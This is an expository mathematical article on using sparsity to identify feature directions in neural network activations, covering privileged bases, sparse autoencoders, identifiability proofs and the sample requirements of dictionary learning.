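# Sparsity as a Criterion for Identifying Features in Neural Activations

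## Which directions in a network's activations carry meaning

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. An activation vector with d numbers is a point x in a d-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, want to translate these points into statements like "this text is in French". Many assume that each such property has its own direction in the space, and that a point's distance along that direction gives the property's strength. These directions are hard to find, and one proposed criterion for choosing them is sparsity, which favors the set of directions that describes the points with the most coefficients equal to zero.

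A layer with two neurons can illustrate how sparsity picks out directions. Suppose its activations depend on two sources, French text and computer code, which never occur together. French text of strength 5 produces the point (3, 4), and code of strength 5 produces (−4, 3). Changing the strength only moves a point along its own line, so all the points lie on two lines through the origin. With one axis per neuron, every point has two nonzero coordinates, because both neurons respond to both kinds of text. With one axis along each line, the French point becomes (5, 0) and the code point becomes (0, 5). Any other pair of axes gives two nonzero coordinates to the points on at least one of the lines. Counting nonzero coordinates therefore identifies the two lines without any information about what the texts were.

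### Why the choice of basis is free

A basis is a set of d directions that combine in exactly one way to form each point x. The amount of each direction in x is a coordinate, which is a linear function of x. The neurons form one basis, but every invertible d × d matrix defines another, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the one in which the activations are stored.

Suppose a layer outputs the activation vector x, and the next layer begins by multiplying x by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, we can change the preceding weights so that the layer outputs Mx, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The next layer then computes (WM⁻¹)(Mx) = Wx, so the network's outputs stay the same even though every number in the activation vector may have changed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* for word embeddings, the vectors that a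 language model assigns to words, and conclude that studying their individual coordinates makes no sense.

The argument fails when an operation acts on each coordinate separately. This is usually an activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 3). If the quarter turn comes first, it gives (4, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so no later matrix can simply undo the rotation. Only reordering the coordinates and scaling them by positive factors commute with ReLU. Elhage and colleagues use "privileged basis" for a basis that the architecture singles out in this way, and "neuron" only for the directions of such a basis.

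A privileged basis is not necessarily meaningful. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are common in language models.

### The residual stream

In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) whose activation function privileges the directions of individual neurons. The residual stream, a vector to which every block adds its output, has no such privileged directions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that blocks read from and write to this stream only through linear maps, so rotating the stream and all the matrices that touch it would leave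 the model's behaviour unchanged. In a numerical check in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotating both preserved the computation to about 10⁻¹⁴, while rotating the stream without adjusting the matrices changed the function.

A network's activations can't always be rotated without changing its output. Normalization steps can interfere by applying a separate gain to each coordinate, though one can often multiply those gains into the next matrix first. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds the case of an output matrix that shares its weights with the input embedding and stays frozen during training, so it cannot be adjusted to compensate for a rotation.

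Trained models also depart from the theory in a way that the architecture does not explain. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread thinly over all the coordinates, and the values in an activation vector would look roughly Gaussian, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation brought it back to almost exactly 3. They ruled out normalization as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error, which left them suspecting Adam, the training algorithm, because it scales the update of each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*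 supports this explanation with a very small model of 12 million parameters, which showed no privileged basis in the stream when trained by plain stochastic gradient descent.

This alignment probably matters little to someone looking for meaning. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each residual stream coordinate of one language model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, then repeated the matching after random rotations. Across twelve pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the native coordinates and 0.25 for the rotated ones. The native coordinates had the higher correlation in every pair, and in a separate set of models the difference grew during training, but the best rotation the researchers found did far better than both the native coordinates and the random rotations. *Contravariance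 Theory* (2026) locates the privileged axes of transformers in the MLP and attention branches and finds none in the residual stream. The two results conflict on whether the stream has any preferred axes, but neither supports reading features directly off its coordinates.

### Sources and identifiability

If the network does not mark the right basis, a researcher has to bring in an assumption about what the right one would look like. The standard model supposes n sources with strengths s₁, …, sₙ, each with its own direction aᵢ, so that

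x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ,

or x = As for short, where the directions are the columns of the matrix A. A feature, in the simplest account, is a variable that the network represents in just this form, with one direction and one strength. The linearity is itself an assumption. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, defend it with a theoretical argument that networks trained for classification recover the sources up to a linear map, provided that the map from sources to activations is invertible and that every source matters for the task.

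Recovering the sources only up to a linear map leaves the basis undetermined, because x = As and x = (AM⁻¹)(Ms) fit the data equally well for any invertible matrix M. The sources are identifiable when the data and some criterion together exclude every M except those that reorder or rescale the sources. These two ambiguities always remain, because the numbering of sources is arbitrary, and doubling a source's strength while halving the length of its direction gives the same point, as does reversing both signs.

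Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar way of choosing axes from data, cannot do the job. PCA looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and whose coordinates are uncorrelated. Return to the two lines, and let the strengths vary and take either sign equally often, with the same variance σ² for both sources. The covariance of s₁ and s₂ is zero, since one of them is always zero and both have mean zero. Now turn the axes by any angle θ. The new coordinates are

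y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

The variance of y₁ is σ²(cos²θ + sin²θ) = σ², and the same holds for y₂. Their covariance is −σ² sin θ cos θ + σ² sin θ cos θ = 0. PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish one rotation from another, even though a plot of the points shows two lines. If the sources had unequal variances, PCA would select one rotation, but it would find the sources only if their directions happened to be perpendicular, which no general principle guarantees.

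PCA misses the information in statistics beyond pairwise correlation. Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated this in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart and generated a new picture with similar pair statistics, but it didn't contain the lines. The lines reappeared when they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead.

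### Measuring sparsity

The l0 count of a basis is the average number of nonzero coordinates per input. In the opening example, it is 1 for the axes along the lines and 2 for the neurons. The count is not a true norm, though people customarily call it one. Doubling a vector doubles any norm but leaves the count unchanged.

Counts are hard to minimize because they change in whole-number steps, which give an optimizer no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the average l1 norm, where a point's l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The French point has an l1 norm of 5 when one axis lies along its own line, 3 + 4 = 7 on the neuron axes, and about 7.07 on axes at 45 degrees to the line. So among perpendicular axes of unit length, the average l1 norm is also lowest when the axes lie along the lines.

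The l1 norm differs from the l0 count in two ways. First, it depends on scale, so lengthening the basis vectors lowers it by shrinking all the coordinates, even though no more of them become zero. Researchers prevent this by fixing the vectors' length or the variance of the coordinates. Second, it depends on the size of the coordinates as well as how many are nonzero. A single coordinate of 5 has a larger l1 norm than two coordinates of 2, so a method that minimizes the l1 norm can choose a solution with more nonzero coordinates than necessary.

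### More features than dimensions

A basis has exactly d directions, but a network may represent more than d features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but when each feature was rarely active, they stored additional ones along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can filter out small disturbances.

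Describing such a space requires a dictionary, which is a set of directions, possibly more than d, of which a few combine to rebuild each activation vector. The number of directions is the dictionary's width. When the width exceeds d, the coefficients are ambiguous even if the directions are fixed. For example, three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so the coefficients (5, 0, 0) and (6, 1, 1) describe the same point, as do infinitely many others. The sparsity criterion must then determine the coefficients as well as the directions, and whether the answer is unique depends on how the directions overlap.

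Finding the sparsest coefficients exactly is computationally intractable in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates them with a small network. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the activity of unit i, called a latent, as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ,

where Wₑ is a weight matrix and b_d and bₑ are offsets. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its latent's activity. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a multiple of the l1 cost of the latents. They applied this to 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, with widths from 512 to 131,072. They preferred an encoder this simple partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself has no means of reading.

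The user of an SAE still has to choose its width and the weight of the l1 penalty. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, report that Sharkey and colleagues closely recovered known directions from artificial data once both settings were right. Results were mixed on real networks, where the true features are unknown.

### From image patches to language models

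The idea is older than its use on artificial networks. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that a sensory system should recode its input into statistically independent elements, and that one way to do this is with a code in which each element has low entropy, meaning that its value is easy to predict. Olshausen and Field turned this into an algorithm in 1996, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They looked for directions that would rebuild small patches of nature photographs from few active coefficients. Most of the 192 patterns they found were localized, oriented edges resembling the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. PCA on such patches does not produce similar patterns. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than input dimensions. According to Klindt and colleagues,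 Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in 2015 and raised people's accuracy at spotting the odd word out in a group from 57% to 71%. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues were among the first to apply SAEs to the activations of language models.

In this early work, Olshausen and Field wanted independent coefficients and treated sparseness as a way to get them. Later researchers disagree about which criterion identifies features. Some hold that sparsity does, and this has been proved for independent sources that are often off. Others hold that independence is the real criterion and sparsity is at best a proxy for it. Still others hold that neither suffices, because real sources occur together or because features do not form a list of directions. The two criteria can select different directions, as the example of the two lines shows. Suppose every strength is exactly 5 or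 −5 and all four points are equally common. Sparsity selects the lines as axes. But on axes at 45 degrees to the lines, the points become the four combinations of ±3.54 and ±3.54, and the two coordinates are perfectly independent, so the independence criterion selects those axes instead.

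## Why the sparsest basis separates independent sources

A plot would have shown the answer in the two-line example, but a layer with hundreds of neurons can't be plotted, so the case for sparsity needs a general argument. If zero is the most likely value of each of two independent quantities, their sum is zero no more often than either quantity is. A coordinate that mixes independent sources therefore has no more zeros than any one of those sources, and replacing it with one of them never raises the l0 cost. The proof is elementary, but it assumes a basis of exactly d directions and activations without noise, because noise would push every coordinate slightly away from zero.

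### The cost of one coordinate

Because the l0 cost is an average count, it equals the sum of the probabilities that each coordinate, from c₁ to c_d, is nonzero:

l0 cost = Pr(c₁ ≠ 0) + Pr(c₂ ≠ 0) + … + Pr(c_d ≠ 0).

If one coordinate is nonzero on 10% of inputs and another on 30%, together they add 0.4 to the average number of nonzero coordinates, whether or not they are active on the same inputs. We can therefore improve a basis one coordinate at a time. Any d linearly independent linear functions of x can serve as coordinates. Replacing one may change the directions of the basis, but it doesn't change how often the other coordinates are nonzero.

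Now suppose the sources fall into groups, with sources in different groups independent but those in the same group free to depend on one another in any way. One group might describe the language of a text (English, French or German) and another its format (dialogue, list or table), if the mix of formats is the same in every language. Every coordinate is a weighted sum of sources, so it splits into one part per group. For example, the coordinate 2·French − German + 3·table has the language part 2·French − German and the format part 3·table.

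In a product-splitting basis, each coordinate has a part from only one group. It is called this because the joint probability of independent groups is the product of their separate probabilities. The claim to prove is that no basis is sparser than the best product-splitting one, under a condition on how often the parts are zero.

### Why adding independent parts removes zeros

Let X and Y be two independent parts of a coordinate. Their sum is zero only when Y cancels X exactly, so

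Pr(X + Y = 0) = Σₜ Pr(X = t) Pr(Y = −t),

where the sum runs over all the values t that X takes with positive probability. The right-hand side averages the numbers Pr(Y = −t), with weights Pr(X = t) that add up to at most 1. An average of this kind cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. The sum is therefore zero no more often than Y takes its single most likely value, whatever that value is. Exchanging X and Y in the argument gives the same bound for X.

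For instance, let X and Y be independent, where X is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, and Y is 0 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Their sum is zero when both are zero, with probability 0.42, or when they cancel, with probability 0.12. The total is 0.54, so the sum is zero less often than either X or Y, even though X and Y cancel whenever both are nonzero.

The bound above is the simplest case of an inequality for Lévy's concentration function, which gives the largest probability that a random quantity falls in an interval of a given length. *Maximal Inequalities and Some Applications* (2022) states that the function's value for a sum of two independent quantities is at most the smaller of its values for each quantity alone. Setting the interval's length to zero makes it a single point and gives the bound.

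Much stronger bounds hold for sums of many terms. Kurauskas (2026), in *An asymptotically optimal bound for the concentration function of a sum*, traces the study of such bounds back about 90 years to Lévy, Doeblin, Kolmogorov, Littlewood and Offord. Exact bounds are known when no term takes any one value more than half the time. For example, a sum of 100 such independent terms takes any given value at most about 8% of the time, the same as the chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 fair coin tosses. A coordinate that mixes many such terms is therefore almost never zero, so only mixtures of a few terms can rival the sources in sparsity.

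### Replacing mixtures with their parts

The bound involves the most likely value of each part, and the l0 cost involves zeros. The proof needs these to coincide, so it assumes that zero is the most likely value of every linear combination of sources within a single group. Take a coordinate c with parts g₁, …, gₘ from m different groups. Setting X = g₁ and Y = g₂ + … + gₘ gives

Pr(c = 0) ≤ (largest single-value probability of g₁) = Pr(g₁ = 0),

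and the same holds for every other part. Replacing c with any of its parts can't raise the cost.

The replacement must also leave a valid basis. At least one part of c is not a combination of the other d − 1 coordinates, because if every part were, their sum, c, would be too, which is impossible in a basis. That part can therefore replace c.

When a part replaces a mixture, the result must still be a basis, which may rule out some parts. Suppose three independent sources each equal 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise, and the starting coordinates are s₁ + s₂, s₂ and s₂ + s₃. Each mixture is nonzero on 19% of inputs, so the average number of nonzero coordinates per input is 0.19 + 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.48. The part s₁ can replace s₁ + s₂, but s₂ cannot because it is already in the basis. Replacing s₂ + s₃ with s₃ in the same way leaves the three sources and lowers the average to 0.3. The proof therefore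 has to show that a mixture has no more zeros than *any* of its parts.

Each replacement removes one mixed coordinate, so after at most d of them every coordinate belongs to a single group. Starting from a basis of minimal cost, the procedure ends in a product-splitting basis of the same minimal cost. (A minimum does exist among the infinitely many bases, though this takes a separate argument.)

The result becomes stronger if zero is more likely than every other value. In that case X + Y is zero less often than X, unless Y is always zero. If the activations fill all d dimensions, Y cannot always be zero, because a nonzero linear function that vanishes on every activation would confine the activations to a lower-dimensional space. Every replacement of a mixed coordinate then makes the basis sparser, so a minimal basis has no mixed coordinates and therefore splits.

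If each group contains a single source, a minimal basis has one source per coordinate, and the sources are identifiable up to order and scale. A researcher does not need to know the grouping in advance, because it is used only in the proof. If a group contains several dependent sources, a minimal basis separates that group from the others, but the theorem does not determine which basis to use within it.

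Sources can meet the condition without being rare. For example, a source that is 0 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.3 meets it, although it is on most of the time. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a related argument that does use rarity. If two sources are rarely on together, a combination of them is nonzero on almost every input where either one is on, so it has more nonzero values than either source alone. The product argument requires independence instead of rarity, and it also covers sources that are often on together.

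### When zero is not the most likely value

The simplest test uses two independent sources, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The source basis costs 2p. Now replace s₂ with s₁ − s₂, which is nonzero only when exactly one of the sources is on. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the new basis costs p + 2p(1 − p). Its cost minus that of the source basis is

p + 2p(1 − p) − 2p = p(1 − 2p),

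which is negative exactly when p exceeds 1/2. At p = 0.1, the mixed basis costs 0.28 and the sources 0.2. At p = 0.8, the mixed basis costs only 1.12 and the sources 1.6. At p = 1/2, both cost 1.

The reversal happens where 1 replaces 0 as the most likely value, so in this example the condition gives the exact boundary. At p = 0.8, both sources usually equal 1, so their difference is usually zero. A search for the sparsest basis then returns a coordinate that is nonzero only when the two sources disagree, which corresponds to neither source.

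One frequent source is enough to make the sparsest basis mix sources. If the sources are on with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference s₁ − s₂ is nonzero with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. This is lower than p₂ whenever p₂ exceeds 1/2, no matter how rare s₁ is. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.8, the expected number of nonzero coordinates is 0.9 for the original sources but 0.1 + 0.74 = 0.84 for s₁ and s₁ − s₂. The rare source keeps its own coordinate, but the other coordinate mixes both sources. Giving the sources different on-values would not prevent this, because a weighted difference can still make them cancel when both are on.

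The sparsity criterion does even worse when the sources are never off. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal odds. Both coordinates in the source basis are then always nonzero. The diagonals s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are each zero half the time, so they average only one nonzero coordinate and form the sparser basis. Apart from scale and rotation, the four points (±1, ±1) are the same ones for which sparsity and independence selected different axes in the previous section.

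With more than two such sources, the sparsest basis still mixes them in pairs. Spielman and colleagues use a theorem of Erdős which implies that a weighted sum of two or more independent signs is zero at most half the time. Every coordinate is therefore nonzero at least half the time, so a basis for d sources has at least d/2 nonzero coordinates on average. The coordinates s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂, s₁ + s₃, …, s₁ + s_d achieve this minimum, which is half the number for the sources themselves, since they are never zero.

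The condition also applies to combinations of sources, and it can fail for them even when each source is usually off. In the earlier example of three languages and three formats, suppose that 90% of texts have exactly one language feature on, with strength 1 and each language equally common, while the other 10% have none. Suppose the same holds for the formats, independently of language. Each of the six features is on in 30% of texts, so the basis of features has an average of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 nonzero coordinates per text. However, English + French + German equals 1 on 90% of texts, and so does dialogue + list + table. The difference between these two sums is zero when both are 1 or both are 0, which happens on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of texts. Replacing one of the features with this difference lowers the average to 5 × 0.3 + 0.18 = 1.68.

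No product-splitting basis is as sparse as this. At most one language is on at a time, so the language features can't cancel each other, and any combination of them is nonzero on at least 30% of texts. The same is true of the formats. The sparsest product-splitting basis therefore averages 1.8 nonzero coordinates per text, and the sparsest basis overall mixes language with format even though the two are independent. Features that describe a choice among alternatives can easily produce this pattern, because their sum is nearly constant.

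### Subtracting a constant from each coordinate

All these failures occur because the l0 cost is lower only when a coordinate is exactly zero, whereas the probability bound depends on the coordinate's most likely value, which may not be zero. Subtracting a constant from each coordinate before counting nonzeros fixes this. The best constant is the coordinate's most likely value, so the cost of a coordinate becomes the probability that it differs from that value. Subtracting one fixed vector from x has the same effect, since the right vector can shift the d coordinates by any d amounts. The sparse autoencoder in the previous section has such an offset, b_d, in its encoder.

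With offsets, the condition on zeros is no longer necessary, because the most likely value of a mixture is never more probable than the most likely value of any of its parts. The replacement argument therefore works for all independent groups. At p = 0.8, subtracting 1 from each on/off source gives a coordinate that is nonzero only when the source is off, so it marks the source's absence rather than its presence. The source basis then has 0.4 nonzero coordinates on average. The mixed basis has 0.52, with 0.2 from s₁ − 1 and, as before, 0.32 from s₁ − s₂, so the source basis is now sparser.

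In the example of languages and formats, the best coordinates for each group become two of its features and the sum of all three minus 1. Their sparsity penalty is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 per group, or 1.4 in total, which is below the mixture's 1.68. These coordinates correctly separate language from format, but in each group a sum replaces one of the features.

Ties can remain even with offsets. When two sources each take the values +1 and −1, subtracting 1 from each gives coordinates that are zero half the time. The source basis then has one nonzero coordinate on average, the same as the diagonals. Such a tie requires a part with more than one most likely value. Here s₁ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so adding s₂ can change which of these values gives zero without making zero less frequent. If every part has a single most likely value and no part is constant, mixing parts always increases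 the average number of nonzero coordinates, so every minimal basis separates the parts.

### Strengths that vary continuously

The sources so far had only a few possible values, which made exact cancellation common. If a source is instead either off, or on with a strength that varies continuously, any particular nonzero strength has probability zero. Zero is then strictly the most likely value, and the condition holds, as long as the source is off with some positive probability, even 1%. With p = 0.8 and independent continuous strengths, s₁ − s₂ is zero only when both sources are off, on 4% of inputs. The mixed basis now averages 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76 nonzero coefficients per input, more than the 1.6 of the sources.

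In this setting, the source basis is minimal even if the sources depend on one another. The assumption is that, for every set of sources that can be on together, their strengths have a joint density, which means that no fixed linear relation between them holds with positive probability. A weighted sum of sources is then zero only when every source in it is off. (The assumption fails if, say, one source always has twice the strength of another when both are on, because a suitable difference then cancels.)

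The proof pairs each coordinate of an arbitrary basis with a source. The coordinates are the rows of a d × d matrix W, whose entries are the weights on the d sources. W is invertible, so its determinant is nonzero. The determinant is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and every column, so at least one product contains no zero. The entries in that product pair each coordinate with a different source that has nonzero weight in it. Each coordinate is nonzero at least as often as its paired source is on. Summing over the d coordinates shows that the basis has, on average, at least as many nonzero coordinates as there are sources on.

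This argument also shows where ties come from. Mixing a source j into the coordinate of a source i costs nothing if j is on only when i is on. Suppose that i stands for computer code, on 20% of inputs, and j for Python, on 5% and never without code. The coordinates sᵢ and sⱼ cost 0.25. The coordinates sᵢ + wsⱼ and sⱼ cost the same for any weight w, because adding Python to the code coordinate never makes it active on a new input. Rewriting the activation vector shows the effect on the directions:

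sᵢaᵢ + sⱼaⱼ = (sᵢ + wsⱼ)aᵢ + sⱼ(aⱼ − waᵢ).

The direction for code stays the same, but the direction for Python can be aⱼ − waᵢ for any w. These choices tie in l0 cost, so the cost does not determine how much of the general feature belongs in the specific one. This ambiguity is related to absorption in sparse autoencoders. If every source is sometimes on without each of the others, there is no such tie and the sources are identifiable.

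If the sources are always on and their strengths are continuous, every coordinate is nonzero on every input in every basis. The count of nonzero coordinates is then d for all bases, so it cannot identify the right one. Gribonval and Schnass (2009) met a related difficulty with the l1 objective in *Dictionary Identification*. The Laplace distribution is a natural model for the coefficients, since minimizing the l1 objective amounts to fitting that distribution by maximum likelihood. But a value drawn from it is never exactly zero, so even with unlimited data the minimum might be only close to the true dictionary. They therefore chose a model in which each coefficient is zero with some positive probability and Gaussian otherwise.

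The argument depends entirely on exact zeros, which limits what it implies for measured activations. When noise forces a researcher to treat every value below some threshold as zero, near-cancellations also count as zeros. Sources whose strengths cluster tightly around one value then behave more like the on/off sources than the continuous ones, and the frequent ones among them can again end up in mixtures.

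### Finding the sparsest coordinate

A greedy search would find the optimal basis. It starts with the coordinate that is zero most often, then repeatedly adds the one that is zero most often among those that are not linear combinations of earlier choices, until it has d coordinates.

To see why the greedy search works, take any other basis and sort its coordinates from sparsest to densest. The first i of them span i dimensions, but the first i − 1 greedy choices span only i − 1, so at least one of those i coordinates was still available when the search made its ith choice. The search picks the sparsest available coordinate, so its ith choice is at least as sparse as that one, which is at least as sparse as the other basis's ith coordinate. This holds for every i, so the greedy basis is at least as sparse in total.

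Coleman and Pothen (1986), in *The Null Space Problem I*, proved that greedy selection yields the sparsest basis for the null space of a matrix, which is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. Gottlieb and Neylon (2016), in *Matrix Sparsification and the Sparse Null Space Problem*, showed that this problem is equivalent to matrix sparsification, the task of multiplying a matrix by an invertible one so that the result has as few nonzeros as possible. Finding the sparsest basis for activations is the same task. If the columns of a matrix Y are N activation vectors, then a coordinate defined by a row of weights wᵀ has the values wᵀY on the sample. The vectors wᵀY for all possible weights form a subspace, and every subspace is the null space of some matrix.

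The difficulty is in each step of the greedy search. The activation vectors for which a coordinate is zero lie on a hyperplane through the origin, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Finding the sparsest coordinate therefore means finding the hyperplane that contains the most activation vectors. In two dimensions, one can try the line through the origin and each point. In d dimensions, it takes d − 1 points to fix a hyperplane, and 1,000 vectors in only 10 dimensions give about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways to choose those nine points.

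Probably no method avoids this kind of explosion in every case. Coleman and Pothen proved that finding a sparsest null vector is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Gottlieb and Neylon proved that both of their problems are also hard to approximate in general. *Inapproximability of Sparsest Vector in a Real Subspace* (2024) studies how hard it is to approximate a single sparsest vector over the real numbers. Its proof uses Littlewood–Offord theory, which belongs to the same line of research as Lévy's bound and also depends on how rarely random sums cancel.

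These results concern the worst case, and structured problems can be much easier. For matrices that describe forests (networks without loops), *A {-1,0,1}- and sparsest basis for the null space of a forest* (2017) gives a method that finds a sparsest basis in optimal time. Activations that come from sparse independent sources have a different structure, which Spielman and colleagues used.

### How much data the sparsest basis needs

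The proof used exact probabilities, but a researcher has only a finite sample, and sparsity is misleading when that sample is too small. If the sample consists of d linearly independent activation vectors, one can use those vectors as the basis, and each input then has only one nonzero coordinate. A nonzero vector can't have fewer, so this basis is as sparse as possible whatever the sources were.

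Spielman and colleagues asked how many samples are needed to rule out such accidents. They modeled n sources in n dimensions, with A square and invertible. Each source is on with probability θ, independently of the others, and its strength is equally likely to be positive or negative. Earlier uniqueness results assumed that at most k sources are on at once and required k + 1 samples for every possible set of k sources. For 512 sources with 5 on at a time, that is about 1.7 trillion samples.

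They proved that a constant times n log n samples are enough, with high probability, if θ lies between 1/n and some fixed constant below 1. For 512 sources, n log n is about 3,200. They also showed that when θ is close to 1/n, the number of samples can't be reduced by more than a constant factor, because every source must be on at least once to be found, and that alone takes on the order of n log n samples.

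The proof resembles the product argument, but it has to cover all mixtures at once on a single sample. In a sample of N inputs, each source is on about θN times, and with high probability none is on more than (10/9)θN times. Any combination of two or more sources is nonzero on more than (11/9)θN inputs, because clearly more than θN inputs have at least one of those sources on, and cancellations are too rare to make up the difference.

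Their theorem compares bases by the densest coordinate in each, not by the total number of nonzero values. Under the theorem, any basis whose densest coordinate is no denser than the densest source must consist of the sources themselves. The sources also have the lowest total, because every mixture in a rival basis has more nonzero values than the source it replaces.

Knowing that the answer is unique does not make it easy to compute. For this they designed an algorithm called ER-SpUD, which replaces the count of nonzeros with the l1 norm and solves

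minimize ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to wᵀr = 1.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Without the constraint, the answer would be w = 0. If r is one of the activation vectors in the sample, the constraint fixes the coordinate's value on that input at 1. Suppose source j has strength 4 on that input and the others are weaker. A coordinate that reads only source j meets the constraint with a weight of 1/4, whereas one that reads only a weaker source would need a larger weight and so have a larger l1 norm over the whole sample. The program therefore tends to return the source that is strongest on the chosen input. Repeating it with many inputs produces candidates, and a greedy step then keeps the n sparsest that are linearly independent.

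If all active sources have the same strength, none of them stands out. Spielman and colleagues solved this by setting r to the sum of two activation vectors, because a source that is active in both can reach twice the strength of the rest. Gottlieb and Neylon had earlier proposed taking r along each of the original axes. This fails if A is a Hadamard matrix, which has entries of +1 and −1 and perpendicular columns, because every source then has a weight of the same size along every axis and the program can't single one out.

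With pairs of activation vectors, ER-SpUD recovers every source with high probability if N exceeds a constant times n² log² n and θ lies between 2/n and a constant times 1/√n. For n = 512, n² log² n is about 10 million. The authors conjectured that n log n samples would be enough. The upper limit on θ means that the average number of active sources per input can be at most a constant times √n, and √n is about 23 for 512 sources.

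This limit is largely inherent to the method. Spielman and colleagues proved that the linear program fails with high probability when each input has more than about √(n log n) active sources, because it can reduce its l1 norm further by spreading the weight over all of them. Their uniqueness theorem still holds there, since it allows a fixed fraction of the sources to be active. So over a wide range of sparsity levels, the sparsest basis is correct but this method can't find it.

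Qu, Sun and Wright (2014), in *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace*, found the same barrier in the simpler problem of recovering a single sparse vector from an otherwise random subspace. Simple convex methods fail once the fraction of nonzeros is well above 1/√n, where n is the dimension of the subspace. They proposed a nonconvex method that alternates between two sets of variables and is designed to find vectors with a fixed fraction of nonzero entries. This suggests that the barrier comes from convex methods rather than from the search for sparse vectors itself.

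Spielman and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 to 60 sources, of which 1 to 10 were active in each sample. A variant of ER-SpUD that looks for new sources outside the span of those already found solved almost every case, except when 6 or more of 10 sources were active. Two standard dictionary-learning methods, each given five random starts, sometimes got stuck in poor solutions even when few sources were active. When such a method returns the wrong directions, the cause may therefore be the optimizer rather than the sparsity criterion.

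Later work lowered the number of samples needed for square dictionaries or replaced the l0 count with a smoother criterion. According to *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025), Cohen and Gillis showed in 2019 that the l0 count can identify n directions from on the order of n³/(n − k)² samples when k coefficients are nonzero, which is close to n for small k. Sun and Huang, among others, minimized the volume |det A| while constraining the l1 norm of each source, and obtained identifiability from about n log n samples. The volume term keeps the search from lowering the l1 norm just by lengthening the directions.

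The theory for square dictionaries is fairly complete, but its assumptions are narrow. Spielman and colleagues noted two limitations of their algorithm: it requires the sources to reconstruct the data exactly, and it cannot handle more sources than dimensions. Their model also assumes that source strengths are positive and negative equally often, whereas latents computed with a ReLU are never negative.

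## Sparsity when there are more features than dimensions

When a layer with d neurons represents n > d features, the sparsity criterion has to determine both the dictionary of feature directions and each activation vector's code (its coefficients). It can do this if few enough features are active at once and the directions don't overlap too much, but only if the number of directions is fixed in advance.

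### When a sparse code is unique

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its n coefficients are nonzero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. For example, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have spark 3 because they sum to zero and no two of them lie on the same line.

If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation vector has two different k-sparse codes. To prove this, suppose two k-sparse codes s and s′ produce the same vector. Then As = As′, so A(s − s′) = 0. The difference s − s′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, because an entry can be nonzero only where s or s′ is nonzero. If it had any, they would be the weights of a linear dependence among at most 2k directions, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k. So s and s′ are equal.

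This condition on the spark is also necessary for k-sparse codes to be unique. If 2k or fewer directions are dependent, some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving terms to the other side so that each side has at most k gives two k-sparse codes for the same vector. With the three directions above, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 becomes a₁ + a₂ = −a₃.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the guarantee holds only when k is at most d/2. Randomly chosen directions have a spark of d + 1 with probability one. A layer with 512 neurons can therefore have unique codes with up to 256 active features, no matter how many directions the dictionary contains.

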